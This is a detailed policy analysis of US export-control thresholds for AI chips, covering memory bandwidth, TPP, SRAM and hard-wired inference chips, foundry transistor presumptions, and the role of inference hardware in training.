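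The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in reviewing exports of advanced chips. It is unclear whether the current version defines those chips by bandwidth.

If Congress wrote a bandwidth figure into law, it could not adjust the figure as easily as BIS can. Memory bandwidth is increasing quickly. The R200's 20.5 TB/s is more than six times the bandwidth of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A limit that covered only the best chips in one year might cover most data-centre chips a few years later. Congress could instead require BIS to consider bandwidth and let it choose the figure.

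### A Nvidia chip just below 1.4 TB/s

Nvidia seems to have responded to the April 2025 restrictions much as it had to the TPP thresholds. Its next product for China was the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation and server card that uses GDDR7 instead of HBM. Press reports in 2025 gave its memory bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s, which is 22% less than the standard RTX Pro 6000's 1,792 GB/s and 2 GB/s below the 1,400 GB/s limit that Intel had described to its clients.

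If both numbers are right, the match is too close to be a coincidence. It supports Intel's account, because Nvidia would have had little reason to choose 1,398 if the limit were 4,000. However, Nvidia does not seem to have explained the figure publicly, and the government has never published the limit.

The new card was slower than the H20 at decode, so in this case a bandwidth limit did restrict the work that the H20 had been good at. The model with 70 billion weights, compressed to 8 bits each, would fit in the new card's 84 GB of memory. But reading 70 GB at 1,398 GB/s takes 50 milliseconds, so the card could generate at most 20 tokens per second for one user, compared with 57 for the H20.

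### Two Huawei chips with the same compute die

Epoch AI reports that the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 share the same compute die, and that both perform 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 1,000 trillion at 8 bits. Either speed gives a TPP of 8,000. The package contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so the performance density is about 10.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
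|---|---|---|
| TPP | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Performance density | About 10 | About 10 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Intended work | Prefill | Decode and other work that needs high bandwidth |
| Reading a 1,024-token prompt | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Tokens per second for one user | 23 | 57 |

The last two rows are best-case calculations for the same model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. The two versions take equally long to process a prompt, but the 950DT can generate an answer 2.5 times as fast. A 2,000-token answer takes at least 88 seconds on the 950PR and at least 35 on the 950DT.

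A rule that measures only arithmetic treats these two chips the same. If an American company designed them, both would fall under 3A090.a.1. If the company reduced their TPP to 2,300 and kept the total die area at 800 square millimetres, both would fall outside 3A090. The January bandwidth test would not distinguish them either, since both are well below 6,500 GB/s, and a limit would have to fall between their bandwidths to separate them.

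Huawei seems to have made two versions because HBM was scarce. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops, which the Chinese manufacturer CXMT could supply in large quantities. Huawei could then keep its HBM for the version that benefits most from it. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as Huawei's previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, but half the bandwidth, so Huawei accepted slower memory to produce enough chips.

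The choice of measure also affects estimates of China's total capacity. Epoch AI converts production into Nvidia H100 equivalents by comparing TPP, so each Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. Epoch estimates production of 750,000 950PRs and 320,000 950DTs, which gives the 950PRs more than twice the capacity by that measure. But the 950DTs would have slightly more total memory bandwidth, at 1.28 million TB/s against 1.2 million, if every one had the full 4 TB/s. Some of them will probably ship with less memory and may also be slower. Epoch notes that its measure leaves out memory and other factors that affect performance.

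Price comparisons also depend on whether they measure arithmetic or memory bandwidth. Epoch assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Huawei price is an assumption, so these ratios could easily change.

### Chips that keep the weights in SRAM

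Groq's chips run models from SRAM on the processor die. The January definition counts only traffic between a processor and separate DRAM chips, so it excludes this memory. Groq's first LPU has a total DRAM bandwidth of zero, although it can read its SRAM at 80 TB/s, more than 12 times the limit of 6,500 GB/s.

Nvidia announced a successor, the Groq 3 LPU, in March 2026. Commonly quoted specifications give it 512 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, no HBM, and about 1,200 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, although these figures still need checking against Nvidia's datasheet. That speed would give a TPP of 9,600:

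1,200 × 8 = 9,600

Groq 3 would therefore fall under 3A090.a.1, and Nvidia would need a licence to export it to China. It would also meet both technical conditions for case-by-case review. An error in the quoted speed is unlikely to change this. Any 8-bit speed from 600 trillion to just under 2,625 trillion operations per second gives a TPP from 4,800 to just under 21,000, unless the chip has a higher TPP at another bit length. The first LPU reached 750 trillion, which is within that range.

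Groq 3 may not meet the other conditions. The January rule's summary limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, and Nvidia announced Groq 3 two months later. But this condition is not among the nine certifications that the regulatory text requires. Nvidia would also need to sell the chip in the United States before the 50% cap allowed it to export any.

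SRAM's main disadvantage is its small capacity. The next table shows how many chips it takes to hold each of two models, with 8-bit weights and one user's key-value cache for an 8,192-token conversation. The cache takes up 2.7 GB in the smaller model. The figures for the first LPU assume 230 MB of SRAM per chip.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Model with 70 billion weights | Model with 671 billion weights | One long conversation |
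|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 1 chip | 7 chips | 3% of a chip |
| Groq 3 | 0.512 GB | 137 chips | 1,311 chips | 6 chips |
| Groq's first LPU | 0.23 GB | 305 chips | 2,918 chips | 12 chips |

An operator has to buy, connect and power all these chips before serving the first user, but the resulting system can be very fast. If each token passes through 305 first-generation LPUs in turn, only one chip is reading its weights at any moment. Reading all 70 GB at 80 TB/s then takes 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,140 tokens per second. Moving results between chips lowers the actual speed, but it could still be far above the H20's 57 tokens per second.

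Needing so many chips makes this design less useful for getting around the export rules. A smuggler could hide a few H20s in a suitcase and run a medium-sized model on them, but would need more than a hundred connected Groq 3 chips to run the same model from SRAM. For a Chinese manufacturer, SRAM would remove the need for scarce HBM but require many more processor dies, which Huawei is also short of. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950 because its Chinese foundry, SMIC, loses too many large ones to defects.

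An operator can also combine SRAM chips with GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* describes the Groq 3 LPU as a decode co-processor for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, where the GPUs' large memory can make up for the LPU's small memory. The rules classify each chip separately, even though the combination may be much better at inference than either chip alone.

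### The reports of a Groq chip for China

In March 2026, a news report claimed that Nvidia was preparing LPUs for the Chinese market. Two days later, Jensen Huang called the story "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware.

In August, *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, Liu's story in The Information, cited two Nvidia employees who said the company would begin shipping small batches of a chip tailored to Chinese customers by the end of the year. Several customers had already placed orders. Tom's Hardware adds that the chip was reportedly a variant of Groq 3 with unchanged silicon, because the original already complied with American export rules. Nvidia could not sell Vera Rubin in China, so it had rewritten the software to let the LPU work with processors available there.

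Nvidia rejected this account too. *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "no LPU sales in the China market today" and no China-specific LPU in its roadmap.

Nvidia's denial is on the record, while the claim comes from two anonymous employees. But Tom's Hardware points out that the denial is narrower than Huang's in March. An ordinary Groq 3 with different software might not count as a China-specific product, and Nvidia could have no sales now but still expect some in December. The spokesperson did call The Information's reporting incorrect, so Nvidia was disputing at least part of it. Nvidia may also have considered the plan and dropped it.

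The claim about compliance is doubtful if it means Nvidia could ship the chip without a licence, because Groq 3's TPP of 9,600 would be well above the main threshold in 3A090. The employees may have meant that it qualified for case-by-case review, which would be plausible for a chip with no DRAM. Even with a licence, Nvidia would have needed Beijing's cooperation. Chinese officials had blocked purchases of the H20 in 2025 and, by August 2026, had only recently told companies they would permit some imports of the H200.

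Whether or not the plan existed, it would have made sense under these rules. Chinese operators could pair a fast decode chip with GPUs they already owned, and the January test would not measure the chip's most valuable feature.

### Better ways to measure memory

Counting all memory bandwidth, including SRAM, would be the simplest amendment, but it would cover thousands of ordinary products because nearly every processor has small, very fast SRAM caches. A 16-core desktop processor might read 128 bytes from each core's nearest cache in every clock cycle. At 5 billion cycles per second, that comes to 10,240 GB/s, well above the January limit, although the caches hold only a tiny part of any language model. BIS would have to exclude these products or set the limit so high that it no longer constrained chips with HBM.

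A rule could avoid this by counting bandwidth only from memories above a certain capacity. A minimum of 200 MB would exclude the desktop processor's small caches and include Groq's chips. The next table applies this test to three chips, along with the measures BIS uses now and a simple speed test. The speeds are best-case figures for one user of the model with 70 billion 8-bit weights.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth | Bandwidth of memories of at least 200 MB | Tokens per second |
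|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 57 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,920 | 6,000 GB/s | About 23,000 GB/s | 86 |
| Groq's first LPU | 6,000 | 0 | 80,000 GB/s | Up to 1,140, with 305 chips |

The MI325X has a 256 MB cache with a commonly quoted bandwidth of about 17 TB/s. The cache holds too little of the model to make decode much faster, but counting its bandwidth would put the MI325X, one of BIS's own examples, far over the limit. Raising the minimum capacity to 300 MB would exclude the cache, but it would also exclude the first LPU, which has only 230 MB. A designer could also split a chip into two smaller ones that each fell below the minimum.

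BIS could address this by counting SRAM only if the chip normally keeps model weights there while running. An engineer could establish from the technical documentation that Groq's chips do this and the MI325X does not. The test would depend partly on the chip's purpose, which officials have good reason to avoid, but how a chip moves model weights is harder to misrepresent than its intended market.

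The third option is to measure how many tokens per second the chip produces on a standard model. This would account for arithmetic, every kind of memory and the connections between chips, and it would give a sensible result for the two Ascend 950s. Regulators would have to choose the model, prompt length and number of users, and the result can depend heavily on those choices. For example, a pair of H20s can beat a pair of H100s when serving one user but fall far behind when serving hundreds. A fair benchmark would need at least one test with few users and one with many.

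The rule would also have to specify how many chips to run the model on. One Groq chip cannot run it, but 305 can run it very quickly. Dividing total output by the number of chips would make the comparison fairer for large batches, but would not show how quickly the system responds to a single user.

Software is a bigger difficulty because a chip can run far below the speed its memory allows, as Chen's test of the H100 showed. Better software could then raise the chip's score without any change to the hardware. A manufacturer that wanted a low score could submit slow software for the test and release a faster version after exporting the hardware. TPP avoids this problem because it is calculated from the highest speed the manufacturer claims.

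A benchmark therefore seems more useful as an additional check than as the main legal definition. The laboratories that test chips under the January rule could run it on borderline products, and officials could use the results when they decide individual applications. A definition that counts the bandwidth of DRAM, and of any SRAM from which the chip normally runs models, would be easier to apply. BIS would have to include that measure in 3A090, because a test that applies only to chips that already need a licence cannot cover a future chip like the H20.

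## Chips that hard-wire a transformer or a single model

Groq's chips keep a model's weights in SRAM, so an operator can load different models. Etched and Taalas gave up some of that flexibility for speed. Etched's Sohu runs only transformers, though it accepts new weights. Taalas's HC1 runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose 8 billion weights are built into the chip's circuits.

### What Etched and Taalas claim

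The table gives the figures commonly quoted from the two companies' announcements. They still need checking against current datasheets.

| | Sohu | HC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Etched, United States | Taalas, Canada |
| Announced | June 2024 | February 2026 |
| Fixed in the circuits | The transformer's structure | The structure and every weight of Llama 3.1 8B |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC, 4 nm | TSMC, 6 nm |
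| Die area | Unknown | 815 mm² |
| Transistors | Unknown | 53 billion |
| Memory | 144 GB of HBM | SRAM for the cache, no HBM |
| Maker's speed claim | Over 500,000 tokens per second from eight chips running Llama 3 70B | About 17,000 tokens per second for one user |
| Availability | Unclear whether customers have received any | Public chatbot at launch, with access for developers on request |

Etched argues that a GPU uses most of its transistors for flexibility. It estimates that the H100's matrix units contain about 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or roughly 3%. A transformer-only chip needs less control hardware and can use the space for more multipliers. The estimate leaves out the memory and wiring that every chip needs to supply its multipliers with data, so the real saving must be smaller. Etched also claims that one eight-chip server can replace 160 H100s, but nobody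 outside the company seems to have published a test.

HC1 avoids the main bottleneck in decode, which is moving weights from memory, because its metal wiring sets each weight's value where the chip uses it. An H100 that reads 8 GB of weights for every token can produce at most about 420 tokens per second for one user. Matching HC1's claimed speed this way would take 136 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 40 times the H100's. Like Groq's chips, HC1 has a total DRAM bandwidth of zero under the January 2026 test.

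Taalas compressed the model's weights to a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers to fit it on one die, and acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse. Outsiders can check Taalas's speed claim more easily than Etched's, because anyone could time the chatbot's replies, but Taalas's claims about power and manufacturing cost are harder to verify.

### Sohu is far above the threshold

Sohu multiplies two numbers that can both change, so the usual TPP calculation applies. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token. If eight chips handle 500,000 tokens per second, each chip handles 62,500 of them and performs 8,750 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, that gives a TPP of 70,000, nearly twice the B200's.

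Etched's test used prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128, and its speed figure presumably counts both. If it counted only the answers, the chip would have to be many times faster. 3A090.a.1 would cover Sohu either way. Even if Etched has overstated the speed tenfold, Sohu's TPP would be 7,000, which is still high enough to be covered.

### When one of the numbers never changes

HC1 is harder to classify, because in most of its multiplications one of the two numbers is a constant built into the circuit.

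These operations arguably count because HC1 calculates the same products as a GPU running the same model, and the formula doesn't require both numbers in a multiplication to be changeable. Entry 3A090 also lists in-memory processors, which keep the weights in place and pass the other numbers through them. HC1 works in much the same way, except that its weights are permanent.

A circuit that multiplies by a constant may not contain a multiplier. To multiply a binary number by 5, for example, it can shift the number two places to the left, which multiplies it by 4, and add the original. Low-precision weights allow a further saving. A 3-bit weight has only eight possible values, so a chip can calculate eight products for each incoming number and let every weight select the one it needs. If 4,096 weights share an incoming number, the chip performs eight multiplications and 4,096 selections, while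 a GPU performs 4,096 multiplications. Taalas does not seem to have published enough detail to show how far HC1 relies on such methods.

If multiplications by constants did not count, HC1 would lose almost all of its TPP score. The main operations left would be those that compare each new token with the key-value cache, where both numbers change. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens, there are about 0.5 billion of these operations per token. At 17,000 tokens per second and 16 bits, the TPP would be roughly 140, less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in 3A090.

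BIS does not appear to have published guidance on this question. A company can ask the agency for an advisory opinion, which would settle it for that company's own chip. Counting the constants seems to be the better reading, because the entry already covers processors with stationary weights and because leaving them out would give almost no score to a chip that does the work of a full GPU, but a designer could reasonably disagree until BIS confirms it.

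### An estimate of HC1's processing performance

Assuming that constants count, Taalas's speed claim gives a rough figure. At two operations per weight for each token:

16 billion operations × 17,000 tokens per second = 272 trillion operations per second

The weights have at most 6 bits, so the bit length, which follows the larger input, depends on the numbers they multiply. Taalas does not seem to have disclosed the size of those numbers. Common choices are 8 and 16 bits:

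- At 8 bits, the TPP is 272 × 8 = 2,176, and the performance density is 2,176 ÷ 815 = 2.67.
- At 16 bits, the TPP is 272 × 16 = 4,352, and the performance density is 4,352 ÷ 815 = 5.34.

| Paragraph | What it requires | HC1 at 8 bits | HC1 at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | TPP of 4,800 or more | Not met | Not met, by 448 |
| 3A090.a.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Density too low | Density too low |
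| 3A090.b.1 | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP too low by 224 | Met |
| 3A090.b.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density too low | Met |

On these figures, HC1 falls outside 3A090 at 8 bits and under paragraph b at 16.

This estimate is probably too low because it uses the speed that Taalas says the chip delivers, while the law uses the theoretical peak. At 8 bits, HC1 would stay outside 3A090 only if the delivered speed were more than 91% of the peak, and few chips run real models that close to their peak. Otherwise, its TPP would be at least 2,400, and b.1 or a stricter paragraph would apply. At 16 bits, the same 91% threshold separates paragraph b from a.1.

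HC1's peak could be many times higher. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each token has to pass through them in order. If every layer has its own circuits, most of the chip is idle while it serves one user. Serving enough users at once to keep all 32 layers busy could raise the total speed by a factor of up to 32, for a TPP of about 70,000 at 8 bits. The chip's power supply or its memory for caches might prevent that in practice, but BIS's method doesn't depend on how much of the peak a customer can use. If constants count, HC1 is very likely a covered chip. Which paragraph covers it depends on information that only Taalas has.

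### The presumption about advanced chips from foundries

Start-ups like Etched and Taalas have no factories, so they send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC, which has to decide whether it needs a licence to ship the finished dies. A foundry cannot easily work out a chip's TPP. Its contracts may forbid it from studying the design files, and the files do not always make the performance clear. The customer may also have another company package several dies together into a more powerful product.

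Until 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised foundries to be suspicious of a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS then concluded that smaller chips could also reach the thresholds in 3A090, and that Chinese buyers were working through intermediaries and shell companies. Its January 2025 foundry rule therefore relies on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which a foundry can check.

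The presumption that a chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres applies to logic chips made with a 16/14 nm process or anything more advanced, or with non-planar transistors. As written in January 2025, the rule lets a foundry or packaging company overcome it in any of three ways:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
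- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. (The rule's preamble does not mention 2028.) The limit for chips with HBM stays at 30 billion.

Foundries estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying its die area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, so the estimate for a chip with a loose layout is higher than its actual count. If TSMC's 6 nm process can fit about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimetres, and the estimate for HC1 is more than 80 billion instead of the 53 billion that Taalas reports.

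Overcoming the presumption lets the exporter classify a chip by its actual TPP and performance density, but does not by itself exempt the chip from export controls. The presumption does not apply to finished computers that fall under 4A090 or certain related entries, so it matters mostly while dies move between the foundry, the packaging company and the designer.

### Approved and authorised designers

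The January 2025 rule named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla. Cerebras was on the list, but Groq, Etched and Taalas were not. BIS may have added them since.

An authorised designer does not need BIS's approval at first. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which are made up mostly of allied countries, and it must not have a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its business. The foundry sends this information to BIS every quarter, with a description of the chips and the number sold.

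This status was meant to be temporary. The original rule required designers to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 to stay authorised after that date. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. After that date, an applicant keeps its authorised status for only 180 days from when it applied. A company that applied on the last day would lose its status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS had approved the application.

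In its paperwork estimates, BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers. It did not explain how the two figures relate, but they suggest that many companies still lacked approval.

Approval may be difficult for a new company. BIS and the other agencies consider an applicant's record of complying with export controls, the volume of its trade in chips and whether it has a "longstanding history of advanced IC purchases". A start-up preparing its first chip has little record of any of these. However, BIS accepts applications from companies with credible plans to design chips, and a refusal does not create a new licence requirement or prevent the company from applying again.

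### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised and are tied to countries where exports of covered chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the new limits depend on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where a licence is needed, and Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, so the new limits apply to more designers.

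The purpose was to stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made abroad. National Law Review (2026) describes this as the third route to advanced computing power that the rule is meant to close, after renting chips in foreign data centres and diverting them through third countries. For example, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and order chips from a foundry in Taiwan as if it were a local start-up.

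Genuine start-ups in those countries face the same restrictions. For example, a start-up in Singapore might design a small inference chip with 20 billion transistors and no HBM. Under the 2025 rule, an approved packaging company could confirm the transistor count and overcome the presumption. Now the start-up may need BIS's approval, or the foundry may need a licence to ship the dies. The chip is no more powerful than before, so in this case the designer's location matters more than the product.

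Holland & Knight single out Israel, which has many chip designers but is outside A:1 and A:5. Its companies cannot become authorised, and the law firm expects immediate disruption for any that BIS had not already approved. Foundries and packaging companies may also lose some business because of the change. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade newspaper article, describes the sharp reduction of a "fast track" that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies had used to process orders from designers in third countries.

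The effect on Etched and Taalas should be smaller. Etched is based in California, and Taalas is based in Canada, which belongs to the country groups whose designers can be authorised. But Taalas's HC1 chip has well over 30 billion transistors by either counting method, and also exceeds the 40 billion limit that will apply to chips without HBM from 2029, so TSMC cannot overcome the presumption by confirming the count. If Taalas had no approved or authorised status, TSMC would need a licence to send the dies to anyone, including Taalas.

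That result does not depend on whether multiplication by a constant counts towards TPP. HC1 has so many transistors partly because its circuits store the weights, and those transistors count like any others under the presumption. How to count multiplication by a constant matters only once the designer's status has overcome the presumption and somebody has to calculate the chip's actual score.

### Specialised designs on an older process

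BIS uses the manufacturing process as a warning sign because newer processes fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, examined whether a specialised chip made with an older 12 nm process could match GPUs made at 7 and 5 nm.

The study first estimated how much a newer manufacturing process helps by itself. It divided the running time of AI software into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm would make the arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each can run 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth would stay the same.

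For a workload typical of language models, the study assigned 64% of the time to arithmetic, 26% to memory and 10% to delays. If delays shrink by a factor of about 2.6, which is one of the study's assumptions, the overall gain is:

1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

Most of the benefit disappears because memory access takes as long as before. Even infinitely fast arithmetic with no delays would give a speedup of only 3.8 times. The same method closely predicted the A100's speedup over Nvidia's older V100 for most applications, but for a recommendation model it predicted 1.8 times when the actual speedup was 1.2.

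The study then modelled a chip called Galileo, which keeps a GPU's matrix arithmetic but leaves out features that AI does not need, such as very high-precision circuits and large register files. Small programmable cores send data to the parts of the chip that will need it, which avoids many requests and repeated transfers. The study compared two versions of Galileo with published or measured results for Nvidia's chips on a standard set of AI tasks.

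| Design | Process | Die area | Peak speed at 8 / 16 bits (trillions per second) | TPP | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo G7 | 12 nm | 498 mm² | 628 / 324 | 5,184 | 10.4 |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 840 mm² | 624 / 312 | 4,992 | 5.9 |
| Galileo G5 | 12 nm | 830 mm² | 1,180 / 590 | 9,440 | 11.4 |
| Nvidia H100, slower version | 5 nm | 840 mm² | 1,513 / 756 | 12,104 | 14.4 |

The last two columns show the export formula's results for the study's specifications. In the simulations, the G7 was on average 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training. The G5 was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training, although it was slower at training BERT, a language model from 2018.

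These results are encouraging for older processes, but they come from a simulation of an unbuilt chip. The workloads include image recognition, speech and BERT, which reads text but does not generate it token by token, so the study did not test decode. The G5 also has only 32 GB of HBM, while the H100 has 80 GB. Software for a new design would take years to match Nvidia's, a difficulty the study acknowledges.

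The density test would work well on a chip like the G7, which uses an older process than the A100 but scores higher because it wastes less space. Both versions of Galileo would fall under 3A090.a.1 on TPP alone, so a designer could not avoid the controls just by choosing an older process.

The transistor limit would work less well. A 12 nm process fits roughly 34 million transistors into a square millimetre, by commonly quoted figures, so the G7 would have about 17 billion and the G5 about 28 billion. Both are below the 30 billion limit, so an approved packaging company could confirm the count and overcome the presumption. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but the G7 would be one. It would still legally need a licence wherever 3A090.a requires one, but the foundry would be relying on the customer's word about the chip's performance,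 which the presumption was supposed to prevent.

Specialisation also weakens the link between TPP and useful work. The G7 has almost the same TPP as the A100 but was 2.5 times as fast at inference in the simulations, because it kept its arithmetic units busier. With the same advantage, a chip just under the export limits, with a TPP of 2,368, could do as much inference as a GPU with a TPP of about 5,900. This comparison is rough, and the advantage would vary by task.

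### How long a fixed model stays useful

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when Taalas announced HC1. An operator who wants a newer model has to replace the chip. Taalas says it can turn a new model into working chips in about two months because it changes only two metal layers of the design.

The company also claims that HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as comparable hardware. If that is right, an operator that replaced the chip every year instead of keeping a GPU for five would need five chips, and the saving would fall from twentyfold to fourfold, which could still be worthwhile.

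Larger models make replacement more complicated. At 8 billion weights per die, a model with 70 billion weights needs nine dies, and one with 671 billion needs 84. Each die holds different weights, so it needs its own metal layers. A denser chip would require fewer dies.

A short useful life weakens the case for controlling finished chips. A buyer who obtained a thousand HC1s illegally could not update them, and they would compare worse with other hardware every year. Anyone can already download Llama 3.1 8B and run it on a gaming card, so HC1 only makes running the model faster and cheaper.

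But a model does its job just as well after competitors overtake it. An intelligence agency that used the chip to sort intercepted messages might be satisfied with the same model for years. At 17,000 tokens per second, one chip could process almost 1.5 billion tokens a day, or about 1.5 million messages of 1,000 tokens each. The case for an exemption would also be weaker if the chip held a much more capable model than Llama 3.1 8B.

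Two HC1s with different 8-billion-weight models could have identical TPP scores, even if one model were harmless and the other dangerous. An exemption for fixed models would need a judgement about each model, so a company that changed models every two months would need a new judgement each time.

Access to the factory may therefore matter more than where any particular chip ends up, because only a company that can keep ordering new versions can keep its hardware current. The foundry presumption applies when chips are manufactured, so the case for keeping it is stronger than the case for controlling every old card with an outdated model.

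## What inference-only chips can contribute to training

Inference chips can help developers build stronger models, so regulators cannot assume they are safe to leave alone. HC1 can only run the model in its circuits, but many other products sold for inference can do some training. Generating text has also become a large part of how developers train models.

### What training needs beyond inference

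Suppose a model has a single weight, 3, and multiplies its input by it. Given an input of 2, it outputs 6, but the correct answer is 10. The squared error is 16, and its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The training software moves the weight a small step in the direction opposite to the slope. If the step is 0.01 times the slope's size, the weight rises by 0.16 to 3.16, and the same input now gives 6.32, slightly closer to 10.

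The forward pass calculates the output, and inference needs it too. The backward pass calculates the slopes, or gradients. It uses the input again, so the chip has to keep intermediate values like this one, called activations, or recalculate them. The last step writes a new weight. Training a large model repeats these steps for billions of weights, on many chips that have to combine their gradients before each update.

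For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight and the backward pass about four. Training also takes more memory than inference. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and some running averages, while 16-bit inference needs two. Training a model with 70 billion weights this way takes 1,120 GB before counting activations, which would need 12 H20s instead of the two needed for inference.

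| Requirement | Nvidia H20 | Apple's Neural Engine | Groq's first LPU | Taalas HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Yes | No built-in operation, but software can construct one | Probably only a software obstacle | Apparently missing in hardware |
| Room for activations | 96 GB | Shares the computer's memory | 0.23 GB per chip | Small SRAM |
| Number formats | 16-bit and others | 16-bit | 16-bit and 8-bit | Weights fixed at 3 or 6 bits |
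| Writable weights | Yes | Yes, with some effort | Yes | No |
| Fast links | 900 GB/s | Not designed for large groups | Designed for large groups | Unknown |

The H20 has everything on the list, and its only handicap is slow arithmetic. Groq's chip has writable weights, but its memory is so small that holding those 1,120 GB would take about 4,870 chips. HC1's weights cannot change, and its wiring presumably does not allow the backward pass, which has to send numbers through the same weights in the opposite direction.

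Slow links make training less efficient on large groups of chips, but they don't prevent it. Nvidia's L4, which connects at 64 GB/s, would take about 14 times as long as an H20 to exchange the same gradients.

### Training on Apple's Neural Engine

Apple builds a small inference processor, the Neural Engine, into its phones and computers. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a technical study of the hardware, found no backward operation in the engine's list of operations. When Apple's software fine-tunes a model on a device, it runs the backward pass on the graphics or main processor.

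The study got around this by building the backward pass out of forward operations. For example, the gradient of a convolution with respect to its input is another kind of convolution, which the engine already supports. A small network trained this way recognised handwritten digits with 90.8% accuracy after 300 steps on an M1 chip. Training was no faster than on the computer's other processors, and the study claims only to show that the engine can do it.

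The engine's 16-bit format caused some problems. Training software often multiplies the error by a constant so that tiny gradients don't round to zero. In one test on older chips, a constant of 384 worked, but 512 pushed some gradients to infinity. Newer chips don't have this fault.

In *Orion*, Kumaresan (2026) trained a 110-million-weight transformer on simple children's stories, using an M4 Max. Apple's compiler builds the weights into each program, so at first every update required 4.2 seconds of recompilation. Replacing the weight files and reloading the programs cut this to about 0.5 seconds. The software had made the weights seem fixed, whereas HC1's weights are physically fixed in the chip's metal.

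The run completed 1,000 steps in 22 minutes. The engine did the forward pass and part of the backward pass. The main processor updated the weights and calculated the weight gradients, which made up roughly a third of the matrix arithmetic. The system reached 0.656 trillion operations per second while calculating, about 3.5% of the engine's measured peak of 19 trillion. Including the time spent reloading weights, the average was closer to 2%. An H100 at 40% of its peak would be almost a thousand times as fast.

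Kumaresan does not claim that the result was a useful language model. Both demonstrations show that software can supply a missing backward pass, at least for small networks. They provide little evidence of how efficiently a data-centre inference chip could train, because it has far more arithmetic capacity and may have much better links.

### How much of reinforcement learning is generation

Inference-only chips can contribute to reinforcement learning by producing rollouts, the model's attempts at a task, since this is ordinary inference. Software scores each rollout, and other chips can then use the scored rollouts to update the weights. A developer may therefore not need the inference chips to do any backward passes.

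Several recent studies measured the share of each training step spent on generation when the two stages take turns. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found 49% for its basic workload and 58% with longer reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion weights. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% when answers can reach 16,000 tokens, and identifies memory bandwidth as the main constraint.

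These percentages include some time spent waiting for slow rollouts. In the *EfficientRollout* test, half the rollouts finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took 88 seconds.

Larger projects often run both stages at once on separate groups of chips. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates computers, disclosed how they divided their hardware:

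| Model | Generation | Updates | Generation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 20 servers | 8 servers | 71% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 7 servers | 2 servers | 78% |
| Instella-MoE | 16 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 67% |
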